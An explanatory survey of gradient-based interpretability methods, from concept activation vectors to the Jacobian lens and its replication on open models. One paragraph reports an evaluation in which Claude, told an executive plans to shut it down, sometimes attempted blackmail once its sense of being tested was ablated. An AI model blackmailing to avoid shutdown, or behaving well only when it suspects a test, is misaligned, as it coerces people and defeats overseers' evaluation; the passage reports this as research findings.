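Exact consistency is hard to achieve, but in practice the scores only need to agree on the direction of the effect, and they usually do. Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement across layers on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (full agreement). The average was 0.84 for a network trained on synthetic pictures of colored shapes and 0.87 for ResNet-50.

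But 23% of the results for the first network and 14% for the second were 0.5 or lower. For each of these, at least a quarter of the layers conflicted with the rest. In one case, crosses seemed to support the class "solid red squares" at one layer and to count against it at the next layer tested. The classifiers for shapes were over 93% accurate at every layer, so their accuracy gave no reason to trust one result over the other.

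Nicolson and colleagues speculate that different layers represent different components of the same concept. Another explanation follows from the chain rule. The Jacobian J between the two layers maps a small step v in the first layer to Jv in the second. Jv varies from picture to picture, and nothing in the second classifier's training makes it return Jv.

### Concepts that occur together

The label on a vector can also be too narrow. Nicolson and colleagues made a version of their synthetic pictures in which only triangles could be red. In a network trained on these pictures, red got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", along with stripes and triangles. Red did not get a high score in the original version, where colors and shapes were independent.

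They think the network doesn't use color here, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. That result isn't conclusive. If the test pictures follow the same rule, every red shape is a triangle, so a network that counted red as extra evidence for a triangle would also make no mistakes. Testing it on striped red squares would show whether it uses color.

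Concepts that exclude each other had the opposite problem. The vector for red tended to point away from the vectors for blue and green, so it also meant "not blue" and "not green". Kim and colleagues had found that the striped pictures closest to their vector for "CEO" showed pinstripes.

The comparison set matters too. For a network that detects skin cancer, Nicolson and colleagues first compared pictures showing each medical concept with random pictures, and their classifiers reached only 50–65% accuracy. When they used pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the concept, accuracy rose to 60–75%. But vectors for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often the most similar to each other, probably because they shared comparison pictures. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could give meaningful scores.

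These experiments used image classifiers, but the same thing could easily happen with text. A vector for "French" trained against English texts may just as well represent "not English", and only a comparison with Spanish or German texts would show the difference.

### Concept Gradient

A linear classifier also assumes that a flat boundary separates examples of the concept from everything else. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption. It replaces the classifier with a copy of the original model, fine-tuned on concept labels to predict the concept.

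Let f be the original model's output and c the concept network's output, both as functions of the activation. We want to know how much f changes when c rises by one unit. Many different steps raise c by one unit, at least to first order, and Concept Gradient uses the shortest:

d = ∇c / ‖∇c‖²

Here ∇c is the gradient of c and ‖∇c‖ is its length. The dot product of this step with ∇f, the gradient of f, gives the estimated effect:

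(∇f · ∇c) / ‖∇c‖²

If c is linear, ∇c is the same everywhere and the result has the same sign as g · v. If c is nonlinear, the direction of ∇c can change from one activation to another. For example, take f = 3x − y and let the concept be c = x². At x = 1, ∇c is (2, 0) and the estimate is 6/4 = 1.5. At x = −1, ∇c is (−2, 0) and the estimate is −1.5. Both estimates are right, because moving x further from zero raises f when x is positive and lowers it when x is negative, but a single concept activation vector could not give both.

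Bai and colleagues compared Concept Gradient with concept activation vectors on pictures whose concepts were known. They measured recall@30, the share of the relevant concepts that a method ranks in its top 30. Concept Gradient did 6% better when each method used its best layer, and 30% better on average across layers. Much of its advantage therefore comes from being less sensitive to the choice of layer.

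Dividing by ‖∇c‖² also corrects some errors of scale. In an example from Bai and colleagues, one hidden coordinate is a hundred times smaller than the input it represents. The usual formula for concept activation vectors then ranks two concepts in the wrong order, while Concept Gradient ranks them correctly. They say such extreme scaling seems to be rare, since changing the formula made little difference in trained networks.

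This only partly solves the problem with coordinates, because the shortest step depends on how we measure length. If f = x and c = x + y, the estimate is 0.5, but stretching the first axis tenfold changes it to about 0.01. This can't happen in the paper's example, because each concept there depends on only one coordinate.

When concepts are related, researchers must also choose whether to estimate them separately or together. Suppose f = x + y, with concepts c₁ = x and c₂ = x + 0.1y. The separate estimates are 1 and about 1.1. The joint estimates are −9 and 10, because raising c₁ by one unit while c₂ stays the same requires y to fall by 10. Both calculations are correct, but only the joint one holds the other concept fixed. Bai and colleagues found that separate estimates matched human labels better.

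The method needs more labeled examples than Kim's, since it has to train a network on them. The usual objection to probes also applies, because ∇c describes the fine-tuned copy, which may detect the concept using information that the original model ignores.

### From a direction to a linear map

For some concepts, even a direction that varies is the wrong kind of object. The relation "plays the instrument" links Miles Davis to the trumpet and Jacqueline du Pré to the cello, and there is no reason for the step from person to instrument to be the same in both cases. *Observable Propagation* describes how Hernandez and colleagues (2023) used differentiation to approximate such relations with linear transformations, known as linear relational embeddings. If s is the activation at the subject and o is the later activation from which the model predicts the object, the approximation is

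o ≈ βWs + b

The matrix W is the Jacobian of o with respect to s, averaged over a handful of examples. The vector b is the average of o − Js over the same examples, where J is each example's Jacobian. β is a scaling factor.

A one-dimensional example shows why the scaling factor β can help. Let o = 10/(1 + e⁻ˢ), a curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, with examples at s = −3 and s = 3. The slope at each is about 0.45, and b is 5. Without scaling, the approximation gives 3.6 and 6.4, but the true values are 0.5 and 9.5. With β = 3.3, it gives almost exactly the right values. However, this β comes from the outputs, not the gradient, and it can correct only the size of the change, so it can't help if W moves "Miles Davis" towards the wrong instrument.

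The natural place to take s is the last token of the subject, the first position where a left-to-right model has processed the whole name. The layer should come before attention has copied the relevant information to later positions, because the Jacobian shrinks towards zero after that.

The approximation can be exact for every subject only if the Jacobian is the same for all of them. Researchers can check this by comparing the Jacobians of separate examples before averaging them, then testing whether the map gives the model's own answers for new subjects.

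### Carrying an output back to a direction

Observable propagation, the method that gives *Observable Propagation* its title, needs almost no examples. It starts with an observable, which is any weighted sum of logits. For subject pronouns, the weight is 1 for "she", −1 for "he" and 0 for every other token. Write these weights as a vector n. If a part of the model multiplies its input x by a matrix M to get the logits, the observable is

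n · Mx = (Mᵀn) · x

So Mᵀn is a direction in the activations, and the dot product with it gives the output that the researcher chose.

To apply this to an attention head, the method treats the attention weights as constants, so the head multiplies each input activation by a fixed matrix W. The direction for the head's direct effect on the output is then (UW)ᵀn, where U is the unembedding matrix. For a path through an earlier head with matrix W₁ and a later head with matrix W₂, the direction is (UW₂W₁)ᵀn.

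MLPs are not linear, so the method uses their gradient at a chosen point. An input with an obviously female or male name might saturate the MLP, so the method looks between the two for a point where the MLP's contribution to the observable is zero. The gradient is less likely to be close to zero there.

Ignoring LayerNorm makes little difference when only the direction matters, because normalisation usually removes only a small part of a gradient in a space with many dimensions. The paper proves that, for a randomly chosen vector in 2,048 dimensions, the expected change of direction is below about 2.5 degrees. In three tests, the directions with and without LayerNorm had cosines of at least 0.997. The theorem is less informative about the row of a token that the model is about to predict, because that row isn't random relative to the final activation.

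The experiments used GPT-Neo-1.3B, a 24-layer language model. Path patching, a form of activation patching that follows one route through the model, found the largest effects in three attention heads. Those three were among the four heads with the longest direction vectors for "she" minus "he". The other head had the longest vector but little effect. The paper suggests that the frozen attention weights may be responsible, since a head that rarely attends to the name can't use much information from it.

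The paper defined a second observable, based on occupations, as the logits of "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" minus those of "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor". Carrying it back to an early attention head gave a direction that had a cosine of 0.97 with the pronoun direction. In a million tokens of ordinary text, the activations that scored highest on this direction were mainly at female names, such as "Rita" and "Catherine". Neither gender nor names appear in the observable, so this readout isn't circular.

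The cosine alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because both observables pass back through the same early heads, and a matrix with only a few strong directions will turn almost any vector to point nearly the same way. A good control would map an unrelated observable, such as "Paris" minus "Rome", back along the same path.

The paper also compared its directions with two that need training examples: the weights of a regression, and the difference between two classes' average activations. For pronouns and political parties, the numbers below are r², the share of the variation in the model's output that the dot product accounts for. For code, they are AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

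| Task | Observable propagation | Regression | Difference of averages | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She" or "he" after a name | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.899 | 60 |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.427 | 0.295 | 0.061 | 60 |
| C or Python code | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.905 | 50 |

The propagated direction, made without training examples, did as well as a regression trained on 50 or 60 of them. The comparison for political parties is rough, because the regression was scored on the held-out quarter of the politicians and the propagated direction on all 80. The difference of averages did poorly, which is not surprising, because it is a displacement and the test uses it as a readout.

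The paper also ran an intervention, adding a vector along the occupation direction to the activations of male names and choosing its length to match the female name's score on that direction. If the model were linear and used only this direction, the occupation output would have moved all the way to its value for female names, but it moved 30% of the way. Doubling the added vector moved it 98% of the way.

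The direction clearly affects the output, but the linear estimate of the effect's size was badly wrong. The doubled vector also moved the pronoun output almost to its value for female names, so removing occupational bias this way would make the model call Mike "she". The paper gives no results for a random vector of the same length, which would help show how much of the effect is specific to gender.

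### Reading the backward pass as words

In observable propagation, the researcher chooses an output and names the direction after it. Backward Lens decodes the vectors of the backward pass into tokens, which may describe the concept without the researcher naming it. These tokens still depend on an output the researcher chose, because the backward pass starts from the loss on a target token.

Katz and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the prompt "Obama grew up in" with "Paris" as the target, as if training the model to complete the prompt that way. At most layers the vectors decoded to "Paris", and some decoded to related words, such as "Macron". Tests on 100 prompts with GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B supported the general pattern. In GPT-2 XL, the target consistently ranked among the least probable tokens when the vector at the last token was decoded. This is expected because the loss gradient gives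 the target a negative weight.

This mostly reflects the target. Suppose the model gives "Hawaii" a probability of 0.6, "Chicago" 0.3 and "Paris" 0.001. Ignoring normalisation, the gradient at the final activation is

0.6 × Hawaii + 0.3 × Chicago − 0.999 × Paris + small terms

where each word stands for its row of the unembedding matrix. The model's actual belief is in the positive terms, which one could have read off the prediction without any gradient. The largest term is "Paris", and it would have been "Rome" if the experimenter had typed "Rome".

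The residual stream then passes this vector directly back to every earlier layer at the last token, and each layer adds to it. "Paris" can therefore show up twenty layers earlier even if the model doesn't represent Paris at that point. "Macron" may show up only because its unembedding row resembles the one for "Paris". Decoding the "Paris" row by itself would test this. Another useful control would be to keep the prompt and change the target, since any words that remained would have to come from the prompt or the model.

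Katz and colleagues' own results are good evidence for this explanation. They edited facts in GPT-2 XL by adding a multiple of the target's unembedding row to an MLP's weights, without a backward pass. On the edited prompts, this worked about as well as leading editing methods, though it generalised less well to paraphrases than one of them, ROME. If the target's row can replace the backward vector, much of that vector's contribution to the edit must come from the target.

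Other parts of the gradient do reflect what the model has computed. The gradient of each of an MLP's two weight matrices is a sum over token positions of a forward vector combined with a backward vector. For the first matrix, Katz and colleagues decode the forward vectors, which are the MLP's input activations. With the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for", one of them decodes to "team", although the target was "Paris". For the second matrix, they decode the backward vectors. Training marks the first matrix with the model's current input and shifts the output of the second towards the target, and they call these two effects "imprint and shift".

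In GPT-2 XL, the backward vectors were longest at the subject's tokens in the first layers and at the last token about a quarter to halfway through the layers, which is where one step of training would change the second matrix most. Decoding was least reliable in the first layers, and Katz and colleagues leave open whether gradients there need a further transformation before the unembedding matrix can decode them.

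### Concepts without a single direction

Concept activation vectors and observable propagation are both used to find a single direction for a concept, but some concepts may not have one. For example, a model might place the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday would then point in nearly the opposite direction to the step from Thursday to Friday, and the seven steps would average to zero, which would wrongly suggest that the model has no representation of "one day later".

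A gradient at Monday's activation can still be correct, because it measures only the effect of small steps from Monday. A single matrix can represent "the day after" for the whole week, because the step to the next day is a rotation by a seventh of a turn, which is the same linear map for every day. The curvature is therefore more of a problem for methods that summarise a concept as one vector than for gradients and Jacobians in general.

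It is still unclear how often language models represent concepts in this way. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues (2025) as evidence that some of the structures models compute with have several dimensions and are not linear. Specht, Krey and colleagues look for concepts as dense clusters of activations, which can have any shape. They took 100,000 token positions from each of nine models, compressed each layer's activations to 50 dimensions with a method designed to keep neighboring activations close together, and searched for clusters. The clusters covered about 65% of the tokens in early layers and 40% in later ones.

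They then used the clusters to measure how similar a model's layers are to each other. A layer should resemble its direct neighbors most, so a sensitive measure should make the neighbors stand out. The clusters scored 2.5 on how much the neighbors stood out, compared with 1.9 for principal components, which are linear, and 1.3 for CKA, a common linear similarity measure.

This is weaker evidence against linear concepts than it first appears. A non-linear version of CKA scored 1.7, below the principal components, so the clusters may have done well because they compare small groups of tokens, rather than because they can curve. A flat boundary may also separate a dense cluster well from the rest. Specht and colleagues use the clusters only to compare layers and models, so their results don't show whether the models use them.

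They also asked a language model to label each cluster in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B by whether the current token or the next one explained it best. In both models, the current token alone best explained more than 93% of the clusters, and the next token alone explained none. A gradient describes effects on what comes next, so if those labels are right, grouping activations by their effects could produce quite different concepts from grouping them by where they lie.

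Whether one direction is enough probably depends on the concept. In GPT-Neo, a single direction accounted for 94.5% of the variation in the output for pronouns but only 43% for political parties. A researcher can check by computing the direction separately on several texts. If the directions differ widely, their average may not describe any of them.

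## The Jacobian lens, which averages gradients over many texts

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, deliberately averages gradients over about 1,000 texts, although the average may describe none of the texts if their gradients point in very different directions. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wanted to find out which words an activation generally makes a model more likely to say, now or later in the text.

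When decoding the backward pass, the experimenter has to pick a target token and then tends to find it again in the results. The lens also avoids this problem because it gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at once.

### Building the lens

Take an activation at one layer and one token position. A small change to it can alter the model's final activation at the same position and at every later one, and a Jacobian gives the rates for each of those positions. The method is:

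1. Run the model on a text of 128 tokens and compute the Jacobian for every pair of positions in which the second is the same as the first or later.
2. Average these Jacobians over all the pairs, and then over 1,000 texts similar to the model's training data. The result is one square matrix J for the layer.
3. Multiply the unembedding matrix W by J. Each row of WJ belongs to one token and is that token's J-lens vector at this layer.
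4. To read an activation h, multiply it by J, apply the model's final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 such pairs. To avoid handling them one by one, the software starts each backward pass from one coordinate of the final activation at all positions together, which gives the summed effect of each earlier activation on everything after it. A model with 4,000 dimensions would need 4,000 of these passes per text, or four million for 1,000 texts. The software runs them only once per model, and each reading afterwards takes one extra matrix multiplication per layer.

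A Jacobian predicts the effects of small changes, but step 4 multiplies J by the whole activation, as if the model were linear all the way from zero. Calculus doesn't guarantee that this gives the right words, so the case for the lens depends on experiments.

Normalisation adds two smaller complications. *REVEAL* (2026) points out that averaging the Jacobians of the final activation differs from averaging the derivatives of the logits, because the effect of normalisation varies from text to text. According to *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), the direction that determines a token's rank in an RMSNorm model includes the norm's learned gains, which the rows of WJ leave out unless the gains have already been multiplied into the unembedding matrix.

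### Why average over texts

Suppose that a small step towards "France" at some layer has these effects on four logits, depending on what the text asks for:

| The text asks for | "France" | "Paris" | "French" | "euro" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The language | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| The currency | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| The country | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

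In three of the four texts, the step raises some other word more than "France", but "France" comes first on average. Gurnee and colleagues hope averaging will have this effect. A Jacobian from a single text reflects both the model's general disposition to say a word and how that text uses the concept, and the average should mostly keep the disposition.

How well this works depends on the mix of texts. If seven texts in ten asked for the capital and the other three rows occurred once each, the averages would be 1.2 for "France" and 2.1 for "Paris". Effects with opposite signs in different texts also cancel, so the lens could miss a direction that has a large effect in each text.

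The J-lens uses the same averaged matrix for every text. This makes its description more general, but the gradient's guarantee about small changes on the text at hand no longer holds.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Three lenses turn an activation into a list of tokens, and they differ in what they put in place of the layers they skip.

| Lens | Replacement for the later layers | Where it comes from | Typical failure |
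|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing: it leaves the activation as it is | No fitting | Meaningless fragments in earlier layers |
| Tuned lens | A matrix and a constant vector | Training to match the model's final prediction | The coming word crowds out the steps before it |
| J-lens | The average Jacobian | Backward passes | Noise in roughly the first third of the layers |

The logit lens is a J-lens with the identity matrix as J. It works well near the output, but *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains that earlier layers have not yet rotated their representations into the unembedding matrix's coordinates. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier work in which the logit lens failed entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

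In one prompt that Gurnee and colleagues tried, the model has to identify the planet Mars to reach the answer "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% of the model's depth it showed fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, with "Mars" lower in its lists or missing from them.

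A larger comparison used six sets of prompts: facts that take two steps to find, associations, questions that mix languages, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming poetry and texts with typos. Completing each prompt requires a known intermediate concept that is neither in the text nor the next word. A lens recovers the concept if the concept ranks among its top k tokens at any layer, and the score combines the recovery rates for many values of k.

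The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step facts and associations but large for the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry.

The test was bound to disadvantage the tuned lens, which is trained to predict the next token, because the experimenters excluded concepts that were the next token. In the association and poetry examples, the next token was only a full stop or a line break. When the experimenters measured how well each lens predicted the model's output, the tuned lens did best at every depth and the J-lens did worst through most of the network. They regard the J-lens's poor predictions as an advantage, which is reasonable for someone who wants to see the steps before the answer.

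A lens can also predict well without using the activation much. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from its constant vector, which is the same for every text.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the activations. On the two-step facts, removing the J-lens direction changed the output probabilities about twice as much as removing either of the other directions. A better test is to replace one concept with another and see whether the answer changes to match. Replacements along J-lens vectors succeeded substantially more often than replacements along the other lenses' vectors in all three Claude models tested.

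### Swapping one word for another

Researchers replace one concept with another by expressing part of the activation as a weighted sum of the two concepts' J-lens vectors, then exchanging the weights. Suppose the "Soccer" vector is (1, 0, 0), the "Rugby" vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (2.3, 0.4, 5). The activation equals 2 times "Soccer" plus 0.5 times "Rugby" plus a remainder of (0, 0, 5). After the exchange, it equals 0.5 times "Soccer" plus 2 times "Rugby" plus the same remainder, or (1.7, 1.6, 5).

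J-lens vectors are average gradients, so the swap uses readout vectors as displacements, which Park and colleagues warn against. The only way to find out whether the swap works is to run the model.

In the main test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". After the swap, it answered "Rugby". They repeated this in 14 categories with randomly chosen targets, leaving out any that were already among the model's ten most likely answers. The target reached the top five in 88% of trials.

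They also wanted to know whether other representations of the same concept would work as well. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model's reply to a request such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. This gives a concept vector computed without the J-lens.

To split that vector, they had to define what the J-lens covers. A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a sum of enough J-lens vectors could equal any activation. They therefore defined the J-space as the set of weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25, with no negative weights. They used 16 for the concept vectors. The sum closest to a concept vector is the part inside the J-space, and the remainder is the part outside.

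The inside part held only 6–7% of a typical concept vector's variance (the sum of its squared coordinates). A second experiment repeated the split on 90 two-step facts. It took the concept vector for an intermediate step, such as "China", from prompts that imply China without naming it. The inside part held about 10–15% of the variance in these vectors.

| What they swapped | Naming an item: target in the top five | Two-step facts: matching answer first |
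|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Inside part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Outside part of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |

Even the outside part's small effect seems to depend on the J-space. A change outside the J-space can cause later layers to write the concept back into it. When the researchers held the relevant J-lens weights at their original values, the outside part's effect fell to zero on the naming task and to 6% on the two-step facts.

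In the naming experiment, they rescaled every change to the same length. This makes the comparison of directions fair, but it also enlarges the inside part nearly fourfold relative to the outside part. The inside part, with 6.5% of the variance, originally has about a quarter of the vector's length, while the outside part has about 97%. The result therefore shows that directions inside the J-space are much more effective for their length, but not how much each part contributes at its natural size.

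### Meaning, or readiness to be said

Some of the success on the naming task is built into the method. The J-lens vector for "Rugby" is, by definition, a direction that tends to raise the score of "Rugby", so adding a lot of it should often make the model say "Rugby". The 88% result confirms that averaged gradients can control what the model says, but a vector with no other role in the model could produce the same result.

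Two-step questions are a better test of whether the vector also represents the concept. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 continues with "8", and "spider" appears in the J-lens along the way. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed to "6", even though they had not chosen the "ant" vector for its effect on "6". Across 50 such questions, the matching answer ranked first after the swap in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

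The vector for "ant" might still contain some of the vector for "6". To check, the researchers compared swapping the intermediates with swapping the answers directly, at different depths. Swapping the intermediates took effect about 17% earlier in the network. This fits the idea that later layers use the animal to find the number of legs, and it's hard to explain if the swap merely inserted the answer.

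The model can also use the same vector for several tasks. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question, however, the ordinary swap put the right new answer first in only 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the swap's strength raised that to 101. The ordinary swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of them may not match the vectors for the number words.

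Another experiment shows that a J-lens vector can do more than make the model likelier to say a word. The prompt implied a country, such as France, without naming it, then asked the model to name either that country or a different one. When the researchers removed the vector for "France" from layers between 38% and 54% of the model's depth, the model could still name France when asked to, but it failed about five times as often when it had to avoid naming France. Removing the vector from layers between 75% and 92% made the model less likely to say "France" on both tasks. So the vector seems to help the model avoid the word in the earlier layers and to promote the word in the later ones.

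These results are good evidence for what Harding calls Use. The later layers draw on the content of the vector, and the answers change in ways that fit the concept. But they concern only some of the things a model does with a concept, as an experiment with a Spanish passage shows. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space and gave the model four kinds of task:

- Asked to name the language of the passage, the model said French.
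- Asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo.
- Asked to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish.
- Asked whether the passage changed language partway through, it still detected a French sentence among the Spanish ones.

The pattern was similar for eight passages. Continuing a text in Spanish depends on knowing that it is in Spanish, so the model must have used a representation of the language that the swap didn't change. "Spanish" also appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all four tasks, including the two where swapping it had almost no effect. A word in the readout may therefore have no role in what the model is currently doing.

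The model can also represent a property without its name ranking high in the J-lens. For a sentence in the past tense, the reading of a probe that ignored the J-space moved by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens's list. The opposite happened when an instruction to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python raised "python" in the J-lens but barely changed the reading of a probe for the programming language.

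The J-lens therefore finds something closer to how ready the model is to say a concept than to everything the concept means to the model. If meaning is functional role, being able to continue a passage in Spanish is as much a part of what "Spanish" means to the model as being able to name the language. The lens covers the part that the model can put into words or use in an unfamiliar task. The 6–7% figure doesn't measure the size of that part, because variance measures how large a vector's components are, not what later layers do with them.

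In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that information becomes available for report and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems. Gurnee and colleagues make the bolder argument that the J-space has a similar function in Claude, though they take no position on whether the model has experiences. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a word in Claude's J-space as being "on its mind". The phrase fits "spider" in the question about legs, but it's misleading for "Spanish" in the continuation task, because the model doesn't seem to use that word even though it appears in the readout.

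J-space words can also affect decisions. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email, learns that an executive plans to shut it down, and finds material it could use for blackmail. The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. Removing the vectors for these and related words reduced the share of runs in which the model said it was in a test from 71% to 3%. The model then attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. Most runs still ended in a refusal, so its good behavior depended only partly on recognizing the test. This is useful evidence for an auditor, although a model with the same number of unrelated vectors removed would be a fairer comparison than the unmodified model.

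### Design choices

An average Jacobian depends on several decisions, and Gurnee and colleagues tested the main ones on Sonnet 4.5. They measured how well each version recovered intermediate concepts and how much removing its vectors changed the output.

**Target layer.** The Jacobian can end at the last layer's activation or one layer earlier. Including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier, perhaps because that layer mainly adjusts the next-token prediction. The standard version for Sonnet 4.5 therefore ends at the second-to-last layer, which recovered intermediates slightly better.

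**Frozen attention.** A change to an activation can alter both what later attention heads attend to and the information they carry. Treating the attention pattern as fixed removes the first effect. This sometimes gave vectors with a larger causal effect, even though the frozen Jacobian leaves out a real part of the model's response. That may be because the removal test makes a large change, taking out a whole component of the activation, and freezing also helped relevance patching predict the effects of large changes.

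**Present or future positions.** The standard lens includes an activation's effects on its own position and all later ones. One alternative keeps only the effect on the present position, which makes it more like the logit lens, and another keeps only the effects on later positions. The researchers found that the versions behaved fairly similarly. In a 128-token text, only 128 of the 8,256 pairs of positions, or 1.6%, link a position with itself. But the residual stream carries an activation straight up to the output at its own position, so each of those pairs can contribute a lot to the average.

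**Means or medians.** Some texts and positions produce very large Jacobians, which can dominate a mean. Taking medians instead made little difference overall.

**Number and type of texts.** The J-lens beat the logit lens and the tuned lens with as few as ten texts, and increasing the number to 1,000 improved it modestly. Restricting the kinds of text or leaving out the first few tokens of each didn't help noticeably.

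Ten texts are enough to fit a lens, so fitting one takes little compute, but this result is less informative about the reason for averaging. Ten texts already contain 1,280 token positions with very different contexts, and even a lens made from one text averages over 128 positions. A comparison with the Jacobian at a single position would show more directly how much averaging contributes.

Most of these results come from Claude models, whose weights aren't public. Anthropic has released code for fitting the lens to open models, and Neel Nanda's invited commentary includes a replication of some of the findings on an open model.

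### Which layers are readable

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives coherent words between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Gurnee and colleagues identified this range from several measurements that change at similar layers:

- **Peakedness.** In the first third of the layers, the scores are spread over the vocabulary much as random scores would be. From there on, a few tokens stand out.
- **Persistence.** Within the range, the same word tends to stay at the top of the list from one token position to the next. Before and after it, the top word changes more often.
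- **Prediction.** The lens rarely gives the model's next token in the early layers. Its accuracy rises slowly through the middle and jumps in the last few layers.
- **Variety of directions.** In the early layers, the J-lens vectors lie close to a small subspace, so many tokens have similar directions. They spread out at around the start of the range.

The upper limit exists because the last layers prepare the next token, so the lens shows that token. For instance, when Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence, "orange" was the top token in the J-lens across a range of layers. In the final layers, the top token was the next piece of the word the model was copying.

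The lower limit is harder to interpret. One explanation is that the lens fails in early layers, because an average Jacobian may be a poor approximation of the many layers between them and the output. The other is that the model needs some processing before it has any content it could put into words, so the early layers contain none for the lens to find.

All four measurements use the J-lens, so they can't show which of these explanations is right. The researchers ran another test that doesn't need it. They replaced a country's input embedding with a blend of two countries' embeddings, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", and measured how close each layer's activation was to the one each country produces alone. In the early layers, the activation changed gradually as the blend changed. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed close to one country's activation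 until the blend reached a threshold, then switched sharply to the other's.

This is good evidence that something changes in the model itself at that depth. It doesn't rule out a failure of the lens, because the early layers could contain information that the model can express before it settles on one interpretation. When the input was an ordinary country name rather than a blend, the country began to appear in the J-lens some way before the 38% mark, so the start of the range isn't a strict boundary. A failure of the lens could also explain the small subspace in the early layers. A product of many layers' Jacobians can stretch a few directions and shrink the rest, which would give different tokens nearly the same vector even if the activations still distinguished them.

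Other researchers have adopted the range for other models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) averages its readings over layers 24 to 58 of 63, the same 38–92%. *U-Space* (2026) reads at two-thirds of the depth in every model it studies. Fixing the layers in advance prevents researchers from picking the ones that give the best result. But the range comes from measurements on Claude, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the transition is more gradual in some models.

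### What the lens can't name

The standard lens has one vector per token, so it can't give a single name to a concept that takes several tokens to write. The lens showed "black" while Sonnet 4.5 was processing the emails in the blackmail scenario, and "phot" on a question that required the concept of photosynthesis. "Prompt injection", a type of attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two words, and the reader has to notice that they belong together. If a concept has no short name at all, its effects may be spread over many tokens, and the readout may not reveal it.

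Extending the method is complicated because a long word's probability depends on the model first producing the word's opening tokens. Gurnee and colleagues tried an alternative they call the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they collected passages that lead up to the word and averaged the activations just before it. They then subtracted the average for all words and multiplied by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. Under idealised assumptions, this approximates the average gradient without computing any gradients.

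On 126 questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long, the J-lens did well with single tokens but much worse with longer words. The template lens did about equally well at every length. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer too early, and some words turn up at the top of its lists for no apparent reason. The final-layer readout included the next word in the top ten only 67% of the time when that word was in its vocabulary.

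A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear at one position, but the list doesn't show that the eight legs belong to the spider. The sentences "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" could in principle give the same list, although the model must track who chased whom to answer questions about them. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may combine its concepts in ways the J-space doesn't capture.

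Some readouts make no sense even in the middle layers. The researchers say this isn't typical but haven't measured how often it happens. The cause could be noise from the averaging, a concept without a one-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise. A nonsensical list is therefore weak evidence that the activation contains nothing of interest. A sensible list needs checking too, since a reader who expects a certain concept can easily find a related word among the top 25. A swap is a better test of whether the model uses the concept.

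## Independent checks of the Jacobian lens

Researchers outside Anthropic have fitted the J-lens to open models, analyzed its averaging mathematically, and compared its readouts with known labels. Nearly all of this work is in preprints and forum posts, so it has had little formal review.

### A replication on Qwen

Anthropic sent Neel Nanda a draft and asked him to review it publicly. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. They used 25 texts, whereas Anthropic used 1,000, and left out the first four tokens of each because the activation vectors there are unusually long.

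Several findings replicated, but more weakly. In the early and middle layers, the J-lens agreed with the model's own ranking of possible answers better than the logit lens did, but the difference was not significant. The layers again formed bands with similar J-lens vectors, but the bands overlapped more than in Claude.

Nanda considers whether "France" and "Paris" merely share a general French direction, so that swapping either one pushes the model along it. The earlier effect of swapping intermediates in Claude counts against this. But the two swaps worked about equally well in some of the Qwen prompts he looked at, so the simpler explanation is still possible for those prompts.

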